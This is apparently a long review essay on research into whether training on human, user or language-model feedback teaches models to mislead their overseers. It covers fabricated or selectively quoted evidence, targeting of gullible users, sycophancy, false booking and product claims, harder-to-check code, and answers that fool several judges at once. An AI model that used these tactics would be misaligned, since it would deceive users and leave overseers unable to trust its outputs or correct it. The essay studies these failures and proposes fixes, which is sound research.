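They did not repeat the human study, so there are no approval or false positive rates for the corrected model. They argue that a policy that no longer exploits its reward model is unlikely to exploit people either, and Wen's own account of how the effect arises supports this. They also did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward, but that reward model never saw the passage even when it was learning from human verdicts, so it very likely had the same problem.

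The training code also cut text from the programming problem descriptions, but only from about 30 to 35% of them. It also capped programs at 384 tokens, which could have favoured dense code that people find hard to read. In another version of the post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Chandna's team say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming effect, but they didn't test this with corrected training. The programming reward was based on running the programs, so it partly reflected whether they were correct. The rise in false positives from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the less damaged of the two main findings, though it depends on ten evaluators and a reward that Wen's team wrote by hand.

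### The reply, and the meaning of "unintended"

The same version of the post includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that popular reinforcement learning software, including the trlx library they used, commonly truncates its inputs. The largest AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, they say, but many others may not be able to. They say the passage was missing because they were simulating realistic supervision, since people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article. Earlier research on debate had also withheld the text from its judges.

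Chandna and colleagues point out that those earlier judges had help. Depending on the experiment, a second model argued the other side, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Wen's reward model was given only the argument. Chandna and colleagues say developers of a commercial system would treat both the missing passage and the shortened one as major bugs.

The reply is reasonable about hurried people but less convincing about this reward model. Someone with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quoted sentence, as Wen's evaluators could. A faithful simulation of haste would therefore give the reward model part of the passage, but it was given none. Haste among the raters is also no reason to hide the passage from the policy, because a developer would still want the model to have read the text it was answering questions about. The only defence for hiding it from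 the policy is that the software often does so.

The two teams also disagree about whether the misleading was "unintended". Wen and colleagues call it unintended when the rewards, data and prompts used in training are innocuous and do not deliberately steer the model towards bad behaviour. They contrast their work with studies that instruct a model to deceive, train it on examples of malicious behaviour, or use brittle rewards designed to be hacked. Chandna's team think Wen's set-up favoured misleading arguments so much that the study belongs with those studies.

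In their reply, Wen's team say that intention is a matter of degree and describe their work as a "model organism", a model that researchers build to show a problem so that they can study it. They stand by their claim that it illustrates unintended deception. A commenter on the post objects that they had not understood the study this way, and neither had researchers who cited it. The objection is fair, because the original abstract describes "a standard RLHF pipeline".

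The word "unintended" implies two claims here. The first is that nobody tried to make the model mislead people. Wen's team have a good case for this, because they did not ask for deception or reward it as such, and the policy never trained on the verdicts of the people it later misled. The second is that the training resembled what developers ordinarily do. The setup does not support this claim, because the policy could read a tenth of the passage and the overseer could read none of it.

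### How much of the finding is left

Nobody has disputed the human measurements. When the training overseer could see none of the relevant text, people who did have the text became about 24 points more likely to approve the policy's wrong answers. This is good evidence that training with an uninformed overseer can produce errors that mislead a better-informed one who is short of time, but weak evidence about ordinary training on human ratings, where a developer would normally show the material to both the policy and the reward model. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that learned from their users' feedback.

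The reading task is also an odd example of a strong model exploiting an overseer who knows less. The policy had somewhat more information than the reward model because it was given the opening of the story, but neither could have determined the answer to most questions. The task seems closer to Zhou's experiment, in which the policy and its judge started as the same model, than to an expert deceiving a layman.

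The study also cannot show whether a larger gap between model and evaluator leads to more exploitation. Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task and, as they acknowledge, did not compare more and less capable evaluators. Chandna's corrected run and ablation compare two levels of access to the passage, but access changed for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy may have risen because the overseer could now check the answers or because the policy could now read the passage. Separating these explanations would require a run that gives the policy the whole passage and hides it only from the reward model, which neither team reports.

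## Does feedback from ordinary users have the same effect?

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up in a chat window has no such incentive to check the answer, and often can't, because they asked about something they didn't know. They rate the conversation right after having it. If the advice was bad, they may not find out until weeks later, when their rating is already in the training data. Developers still want this feedback because it is free and comes from the people who use the product.

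The model can also learn more about a user than about an annotator, because the user's own messages give it something to adapt to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can gain only from tricks that work on annotators in general. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish annotators from users in their criticism of Wen's study.

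### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those verdicts. They repeated this until the reward stopped rising. Other language models played the users in four settings:

- In therapy-talk, the user describes a temptation, such as drug use, and approves of encouragement.
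- In political questions, the user reveals an opinion and approves of agreement.
- In action advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.
- In booking assistance, the user wants a flight or something similar, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error.

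Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. In the first two, the model flattered users, which does not depend on the user knowing less than the model. In booking assistance, the user does lack information that the model has, much like the hidden error log in Lang and colleagues' example. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had not yet tried to book, or to talk the user out of the trip.

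Not all real users would reward a model for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of users, of whom as few as 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to encourage the gameable users and give the others proper advice. It recognised gameable users from background details that suggested gullibility or dependence, though less obvious cues also worked.

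A small minority of gameable users is enough because a model can target them without losing reward from other users. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement gains one point from each of them and loses one from anyone else. Encouraging everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the gameable users changes it by +0.02. That average gain is tiny, but no loss offsets it in conversations with those users.

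Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, which helped only in part. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In booking assistance, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

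All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a susceptible minority, but not how large that minority is among real users.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

Targeting requires some sign of who is susceptible. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Such users make up 24.6% of the published profiles, and the researchers varied this share from 0 to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be at fault.

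Before training, the model cleared 34% of the at-fault writers of blame. Every extra 10 points of validation-seekers in training raised this figure by about 3 to 4 points, and without any such users it stayed where it was. The model also cleared more of the writers who were not at fault. To separate worse judgement from greater leniency, Zhang and colleagues used two quantities from signal detection theory:

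d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

H is the share of blameless writers that the model clears, F is the share of at-fault writers that it clears, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more leniency. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. From starting values of 61% for H and 34% for F, those changes raise H to roughly 79% and F to roughly 49%. The model could tell the two groups apart as well as before, but it was more willing to clear writers in both.

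Asking for honesty gave users no measurable protection. When writers who were at fault asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, training raised the share it told were not at fault by 11 points, compared with 13 points without the request. Users who wanted candour did not counteract this effect during training, probably because the model seldom challenged anyone and so gave them little candour to reward. When Zhang and colleagues stated what each user wanted during training, the model targeted users much as in Williams's experiment. It cleared at least 96% of those seeking validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than before with the rest.

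The writer knows more about the dispute than the model does, so this is flattery rather than exploitation of missing knowledge. It is still hard for a developer to notice. Zhang's Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original on standard sycophancy tests, even though the share of at-fault writers they cleared rose by 6 to 25 points. Williams's models also often scored no worse on such tests after training, and safety data improved their scores without removing the behaviour.

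### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two statements, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and neither statement reports a training run without the new signal,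 so the explanation is plausible but untested.

Automatic evaluations of the update were generally positive, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

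OpenAI monitored the released model for two days, including what users said about it, and by Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The episode was mostly flattery. OpenAI's list of the harms includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and a user can approve of all these without being deceived about any fact. Users' lack of knowledge played a smaller part, in cases where they could not foresee how a decision would turn out. Neither statement gives figures on whether the answers became less accurate. OpenAI lacked information more clearly than its users did, because it had plenty of approval data but no measurement of what had gone wrong.

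### Other evidence from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled test in a deployed product. The team trained models to earn "Love" reactions and randomly assigned users to a baseline model or to one that was moderately or aggressively optimised. Each model answered at least a million prompts. Models trained with more weight on the predicted reaction received more Love reactions, but the aggressively optimised one also started ending conversations unnecessarily. The training seemed mainly to affect the model's personality. This is good evidence that training on users' reactions can cause reward hacking, but not that it makes wrong answers more convincing.

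*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of false beliefs. The study used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for those that could distort users' picture of reality, or in which users handed over value judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

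That is a correlation, and it may arise because people who want confirmation give more thumbs-ups. It shows that the incentive exists in a deployed product, but not that training has changed the model in response. Sharma and colleagues also found that some users had sent personal messages written by the assistant and later regretted it, which an immediate thumbs-up would not have recorded.

### What a shopper cannot see

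The clearest tests of how users' missing knowledge affects their feedback use a simulated shop. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built one where the assistant sees a table of features for three products and the shopper sees at most the prices. A shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution, for example, must ask which ones have it. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, chose whether to buy, and compared pairs of conversations to supply the training feedback. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price among the products that had it, divided by the price paid.

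After Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1, shoppers' average satisfaction reached 0.97 while the average score for their purchases fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the shoppers must have bought the wrong thing.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then examined what the assistants trained in this shop told people. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. They controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, and counted how often it claimed that the product did. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

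| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so before training the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims that the product had the feature. After training, it supported about 39%.

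The middle row bears on the knowledge gap because, when the feature is unspecified, the assistant knows no more about it than the shopper does, except that the information is missing. It still learned to claim that the product had the feature, so, like Zhou's policy, it exploited ignorance that it shared. Liang and colleagues say that training amplified false claims more strongly in this case. That is true in percentage points (an increase of 64 against 56), but false claims about features the product lacked grew by a larger factor (5.8 against 4.0).

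They also compared the assistant's claims with its "internal belief", the probability it gave to the feature in a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between this probability and what the assistant tells the shopper. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it. Part of the rise may have another cause, since the claims of an assistant that says yes to nearly everything vary too little to correlate strongly with its beliefs.

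After training, "paltering", or misleading people with true statements, was associated with a larger loss in the shopper's score than outright false claims were. The loss for paltering was 0.89, up from 0.49 before training, while the loss for unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. These figures depend on an AI judge's labels for kinds of speech that people hardly agreed on (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The counts in the table are more reliable because they compare claims with known product features.

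### Rating the advice after the purchase

A shopper's immediate rating depends on what they expect from the purchase, and the assistant can raise that expectation without improving the purchase. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated how the purchase turned out and asked for the rating afterwards, a method they call hindsight feedback. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by misrepresenting it.

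In the simulated shop, this narrowed the gap between satisfaction and the purchase score from 1.68 to 0.23, with satisfaction at 0.41 and the score up to 0.18. The gap was still only 0.37 when the much smaller Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes.

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who used prepared replies from the assistant in 10 shopping scenarios. Each person gave one rating right after deciding and another after those who bought a product had learned whether it met their needs. They measured regret by whether buyers wanted to return the product.

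| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost the same, although one led to nearly three times as much regret. This is the best evidence here that delaying feedback helps, and it comes from real people, though the feedback used in training was simulated.

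How long the delay must be depends on when the consequences appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, N steps of hindsight misjudge the difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It shrinks only because the formula gives late consequences little weight, so it is no reassurance about a harm that takes years to appear and is still serious when it does.

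Delaying the rating also helps only if the outcome reveals the mistake. A buyer soon discovers that a television is not 8K, but a patient who recovers anyway may never learn that the explanation of their illness was wrong. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their later ratings could not reflect whether the assistant had wrongly discouraged them from buying a suitable product.

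## What happens when the overseer is another language model?

Developers can also replace the paid evaluator or the user with a language model. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect today's models to supply the reward for training the next generation, because a program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether people will find it easy to maintain, and because nobody can quickly judge an attempt at a task that runs to millions of tokens.

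Researchers have mostly tested language models as overseers on mathematics, where they can count the errors. The judge sees the whole problem and everything the policy submits, unlike the overseers in Wen's reading task, who did not have the passage.

### A judge weaker than the policy

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was at first slightly better at the problems than the policy. The policy could reason at length before answering, but the judge read only the finished solution. The judge also reasoned before giving its verdict. The researchers told it to decide whether the final answer was correct, ignore persuasive language, and reject any solution that cited an advanced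 result without proving it.

To track the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts say nothing about correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Write TP for the number of correct answers accepted, FN for correct answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and TN for wrong answers rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

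In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 70 are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.63. If it starts accepting 25 of the 30 wrong answers, and still accepts 65 correct ones, its MCC falls to 0.15. Its accuracy falls only from 85% to 70%, but a judge that accepted every answer would also be 70% accurate.

MCC depends on the policy's accuracy as well as on the judge. In terms of accuracy a, approval p, and the true and false positive rates T and F, it equals

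(T − F) × √(a(1 − a) / (p(1 − p)))

MCC could therefore fall because the policy's accuracy changed, even if the judge were as discerning as before. This effect is probably small here. With T at 95% and F at 40%, for example, MCC is 0.61 whether the policy is right 60% or 75% of the time.

In the single-player runs, where no second model argued against the policy, reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily. Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 72.6% and then declined. With the correct answers as the reward, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. The 4.7-point difference is less certain than the rise and fall, because the single-player figure pools three runs but the comparison had only one.

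Training on a weaker judge's approval first raised the policy's accuracy in mathematics to a peak above the 66.7% that the judge scored on the same problems. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key could not find the peak.

One problem from the second half of training shows how the judge failed. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? The policy reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 always comes first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters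 remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total over all possible piles is 704. The judge went through the policy's argument and called it sound, without noticing that its own summary put letter 9 last instead of first.

The judge's written evaluations also became more superficial as training went on, shrinking from 3,000 words to 500. The judge's parameters never changed, so the policy had evidently learned to write solutions that drew less scrutiny.

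Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The policy exploited this judge faster, as expected if a larger gap in ability between the policy and the judge leads to more exploitation. But the change also lowered the judge's absolute ability, so it doesn't show whether that or the gap matters.

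### Why approval is easy to learn

When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on only a fifth of the problems and rewarded correct answers, it did much better on those problems than on new ones. When the judge's verdict set the reward instead, the gap was much smaller. They suggest that a weakness in the judge may be exploitable on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a policy that learns to fool the judge on a few problems could quickly do the same on the rest.

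Two attempts to make the judge's task easier failed. In one, the judge had to choose the better of two solutions. The policy exploited this judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the other, the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.

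The judge's reward was useful early in training. In another run, the team instructed the policy to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Training against the ordinary judge overrode this instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak before the policy began to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win approval than hiding an error. This may change once the policy has solved most of the problems it can and has to win more approval on the rest.

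Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their experiments support this only in part, because both of their judges were weaker than the trained policy. They would need to test a judge as strong as the policy to find out whether reward hacking worsens only when the judge is weaker.

### A judge as strong as the policy

In Zhou's main experiment, the policy and the judge started as the same model, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model trained for two rounds, each with 128 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Its usual step-by-step thinking was switched off, so it returned only a final answer and a short trace of its working.

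Approval rose from 72% to 94% on the full test set of 1,319 questions, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judge might have become more lenient. Zhou therefore kept a copy of the original judge and gave it answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, this unchanged judge accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing.

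The training method does not explain the change either, since approval hardly moved in the control run that used the same method but rewarded correct answers.

Zhou repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of four sizes, each judging its own answers. The 128 test questions were somewhat easier than the full set, so the 4-billion-parameter model starts at a higher accuracy here.

| Parameters of policy and judge | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Approval after |
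|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 billion | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% |
| 14 billion | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% |

The larger models answered more questions correctly but were not much better at catching their own errors. At every size, approval ended at least 53 points above accuracy.

### Errors that other judges accept too

The policy might have found a quirk that only Qwen3-4B has. To test this, Zhou gave the same answers to judges that weren't used in training, including models from other developers and larger models from the same family. The last column of the table is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is zero for a judge that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones.

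| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Difference from correct answers accepted, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge in training | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 36.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 |

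Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. Even Qwen3-14B, which has 3.5 times as many parameters as the policy, accepted 77% of them. Llama's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones fell by almost 19 points, although it seems to have resisted best. Adding its two columns shows that its acceptance of correct answers fell from 75% to 65%.

When Gemma was both policy and judge, training raised its approval of its own answers in only some runs. Before training, a separate judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted 35% of Gemma's wrong answers. After training, it accepted 62% and 64% in two runs where Gemma's approval had risen, and 31% in a run where it had not. Gemma's wrong answers thus became more convincing to another judge in the runs where Gemma had exploited its own judge.

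The last row of the table shows a panel that accepts an answer only if all three judges accept it. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the panel would accept about 47% of the wrong answers after training (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). It accepted 55%, only slightly fewer than Llama alone did. The panel did better in this training run than in the other two, and its average across all three was 65%.

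Zhou attributes the overlap to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. In an invented example, half the wrong answers look plausible and each judge accepts 90% of those, while the other half look odd and each judge accepts 10%. Each judge therefore accepts 50% of wrong answers. Three independent judges with that rate would unanimously accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three unanimously accept 36.5% because they tend to be wrong about the same ones. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the three unanimously accept 73%. Other voting rules have the same weakness, as long as an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer. The argument applies only to judges that go by plausibility, and a judge that first works out its own answer may do better.

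Using the panel as the reward did not help. Training raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after. Training a policy to satisfy several judges at once more strongly favors errors that convince judges in general.

### Did switching off reasoning produce the result?

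Zhou's policy could probably have answered most of the questions if it had been allowed to reason step by step. With such reasoning, Qwen3-4B was right 84% of the time on altered versions of the same kind of problem. After a single training run in that setting, approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where the policy made few errors, approval stayed below accuracy. One could object that Zhou created the large effect by making the policy fail at problems it could solve.

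Zhou replies that switching off reasoning is a way to set the policy's accuracy while keeping the task and the judge the same. A developer would not normally do this, but any policy will often be wrong on problems near the limit of its ability. In Zhou's view, the important factor is how many errors the policy makes. After training, the judge in the reasoning run still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the policy produced few of them.

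Zhou's programming experiment supports this reply. Qwen3-1.7B could reason at length about 120 recent problems but wrote correct programs only about 30% of the time. As its own judge, it accepted 45% of its wrong programs before any training. Zhou then had it write 16 programs per problem and kept the one the judge rated highest. Approval exceeded the true pass rate by 59 points, up from 20 with a single program, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

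Difficult problems can have a similar effect in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared hard problems, which their policy solved 17% of the time, with easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. The policy could write out its working on both. They first taught it to occasionally give an empty reply, such as a single bracket, which some judges accept as correct. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the policy came to exploit the judge in seven of the runs on hard problems and none on easy ones.

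The training algorithm helps to explain this difference. It compares each answer with the others in a group of eight and, if the judge accepts a share q of the group, reinforces an accepted answer in proportion to

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The reinforcement for an accepted answer is 2.47 if the judge accepts only one answer and 0.54 if it accepts six. On a hard problem, an empty reply may be the only accepted answer, so training reinforces it strongly. Lyu and colleagues' judges saw the correct answer, unlike Zhou's, and the researchers had planted the empty replies. Their experiment is therefore evidence that difficulty encourages exploitation, but not that it does so the same way in Zhou's experiment.

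But Zhou's reply answers only part of the objection, because switching off reasoning also makes the errors hard to correct, as the control run's small gain in accuracy suggests. Another experiment on GSM8K suggests how much this matters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been trained to be an assistant. The model wrote out its solutions and judged them itself, and the reward rose with the probability it gave to "Yes" as the answer to "Is the answer correct?"

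This policy began with about 30% of its answers correct, not far above Zhou's, but its accuracy rose above 90%, nearly as fast as when the reward was based on the correct answers. If the number of errors alone decided the outcome, this policy should have been almost as easy to mislead as Zhou's. The two studies used different training algorithms and versions of the model, so reasoning may not explain the entire difference. But the restriction probably contributed to the flat accuracy in Zhou's main experiment.

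A model in training seems able to exploit language-model judges even when some of them come from other developers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, accuracy collapsed while reward kept rising. Averaging the verdicts of the model being trained and three models from other developers made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the correct answer on just 1% of the problems largely prevented it, although this requires some reliable answers.

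Wang also let the policy write out its working, and paired it with a judge of the same size and family. The judge solved 60.5% of the test problems and the policy solved 61%. Over 150 training steps, the judge's approval rate rose from 78% to 99%, while the policy's accuracy fell to 43%.

Here Zhou's ceiling on the gap between approval and accuracy doesn't hold if it is calculated from accuracy before training. For Wang's policy, that ceiling would be 39 points, but the gap reached 56 because accuracy fell. High accuracy at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that longer training is safe. Rentschler and Roberts's policy, for example, was right more than 90% of the time before its accuracy collapsed.

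### How strong must a judge be?

A policy can exploit a judge that is no weaker than itself. Wang's case is the clearest evidence, because the judge and the policy were the same size and solved the problems equally well. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge was arguably stronger, since it could solve 93% of the problems when it was free to reason. But it had little room to reason while judging, because its reply was limited to 256 tokens and had to give the score before the explanation. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about judges that work through every problem before giving a verdict.

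Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training prevents it. In every set-up they tried, a policy trained alone against the judge learned to exploit it. None of those judges was stronger than the trained policy, so the hypothesis goes well beyond their evidence. Wang's picture sum, which fooled a much larger judge, at least shows that being larger is not enough to protect a judge.

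## What do the misleading answers look like?

An overseer at least as capable as the policy can still approve its errors, so training must exploit something besides missing knowledge. The misleading answers in these experiments fall into three rough groups, based on what the overseer needed to reject them. In the first, the overseer lacked a necessary fact or an understanding of the subject. Answers in the second would have failed a check that the overseer could have made but didn't. Answers in the third contain text irrelevant to correctness, such as a statement that the judge agrees, which the overseer only needed to ignore.

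### Evidence the overseer could not assess

In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, one question was about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The correct answer was that this could improve the publications, and the wrong one was that it would increase publishers' funds. The model chose the wrong answer before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, it argued vaguely that publishers might attract more submissions and earn more in fees. After training, it presented quotations with named researchers' estimates, including that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

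Wen and colleagues say these statistics are fabricated. Even if they were real, they would be weak support, because a gain to the national economy is not a gain to publishers. An evaluator who knew how journals make money might have noticed this.

The model also made up evidence before reinforcement learning, but less convincingly. On another question, an evaluator complained that some of the earlier version's evidence was nonsense and some supported the other answer. The later version defended the same wrong answer with evidence that convinced the evaluator. Training made the fabrication more persuasive, as one would expect when the reward model never saw the passage.

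Some of the misleading quotations were real. One question was whether the Belphins, beings in one of the stories, are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but both versions of the model answered that they are aliens. The earlier version quoted a character who says that everybody is happy, and an evaluator pointed out that this proves nothing about robots. The later version quoted a line about the stars, and an evaluator accepted it as the evidence needed. The quotation check that Chandna's team described in their prompt would catch an invented sentence, but it would pass this line because it does appear in the story.

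The later arguments were also more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators easily noticed. After training, it kept to one side, and any error was harder to find. One question asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones. The correct answer was that hybrid journals still charge readers for some articles. The trained model argued that hybrid journals practise "green" open access and full ones practise "gold". It gave the same reason for both labels, that authors can pay to make an article free, but an evaluator called the logic reasonable. Someone who knew the terms would have objected that green open access means depositing a copy in an archive, not paying the journal.

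The evaluators had the passage in front of them, and some would probably have found these faults if they had been given more than three minutes. Wen and colleagues support these descriptions with examples and evaluators' comments but give no counts, so it is unclear how common each tactic was.

### Errors that a fuller check would find

The programming evaluators could run each program on their own tests, but usually wrote only a few. Wen and colleagues show six problems for which the model wrote a wrong program both before and after training. Evaluators caught the errors in the earlier programs but missed those in the later ones. For four of the problems, Wen and colleagues also report the share of the full test set each program passed.

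| Before training | After training | Evaluator's own tests, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 58.3% | 26.8% | passed all |
| 58.1% | 32.6% | passed all 3 |
| 34.2% | 44.7% | passed all 3 |
| 0% | 26.8% | passed all 4 |

In the first two rows, the program that people accepted was much worse than the one they had rejected. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because a program that passes 26.8% of tests would pass four randomly chosen ones only about 0.5% of the time (0.268⁴). But evaluators mostly chose small, simple inputs, much like the easy tests that the model had been rewarded for passing during training.

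The later programs were also harder to read. The wrong ones had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent routes through a program, which rises with every branch and loop). In the first example, the earlier program made its decision in a function called "check", where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The later one instead used nested loops and conditions, so evaluators relied on their tests.

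The reward depended only on whether the program passed two easy tests, so training did not directly reward unreadable code. The code may have become unreadable because the model piled up special cases to pass those tests, or because of the limit on program length that Chandna's team found in the training code.

Evaluators also looked for typical mistakes, and the trained model made fewer of those. In one problem, people queue for a 25-rouble cinema ticket, each with a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must determine whether the clerk can always give change. The model's program from before training read the entries one and two places back in the queue without first checking that they existed. Evaluators spotted this at once. The program from after training included such a check and was still wrong, but it passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

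In school mathematics, the faulty step is usually visible in the written answer. Wang and an AI agent read 220 wrong-looking answers that judges had accepted, 20 from each of 11 pairings of policy and judge. The agent then classified each by its first error.

| First error | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation | 127 |
| Arithmetic slip | 54 |
| Number or relation misread from the question | 28 |
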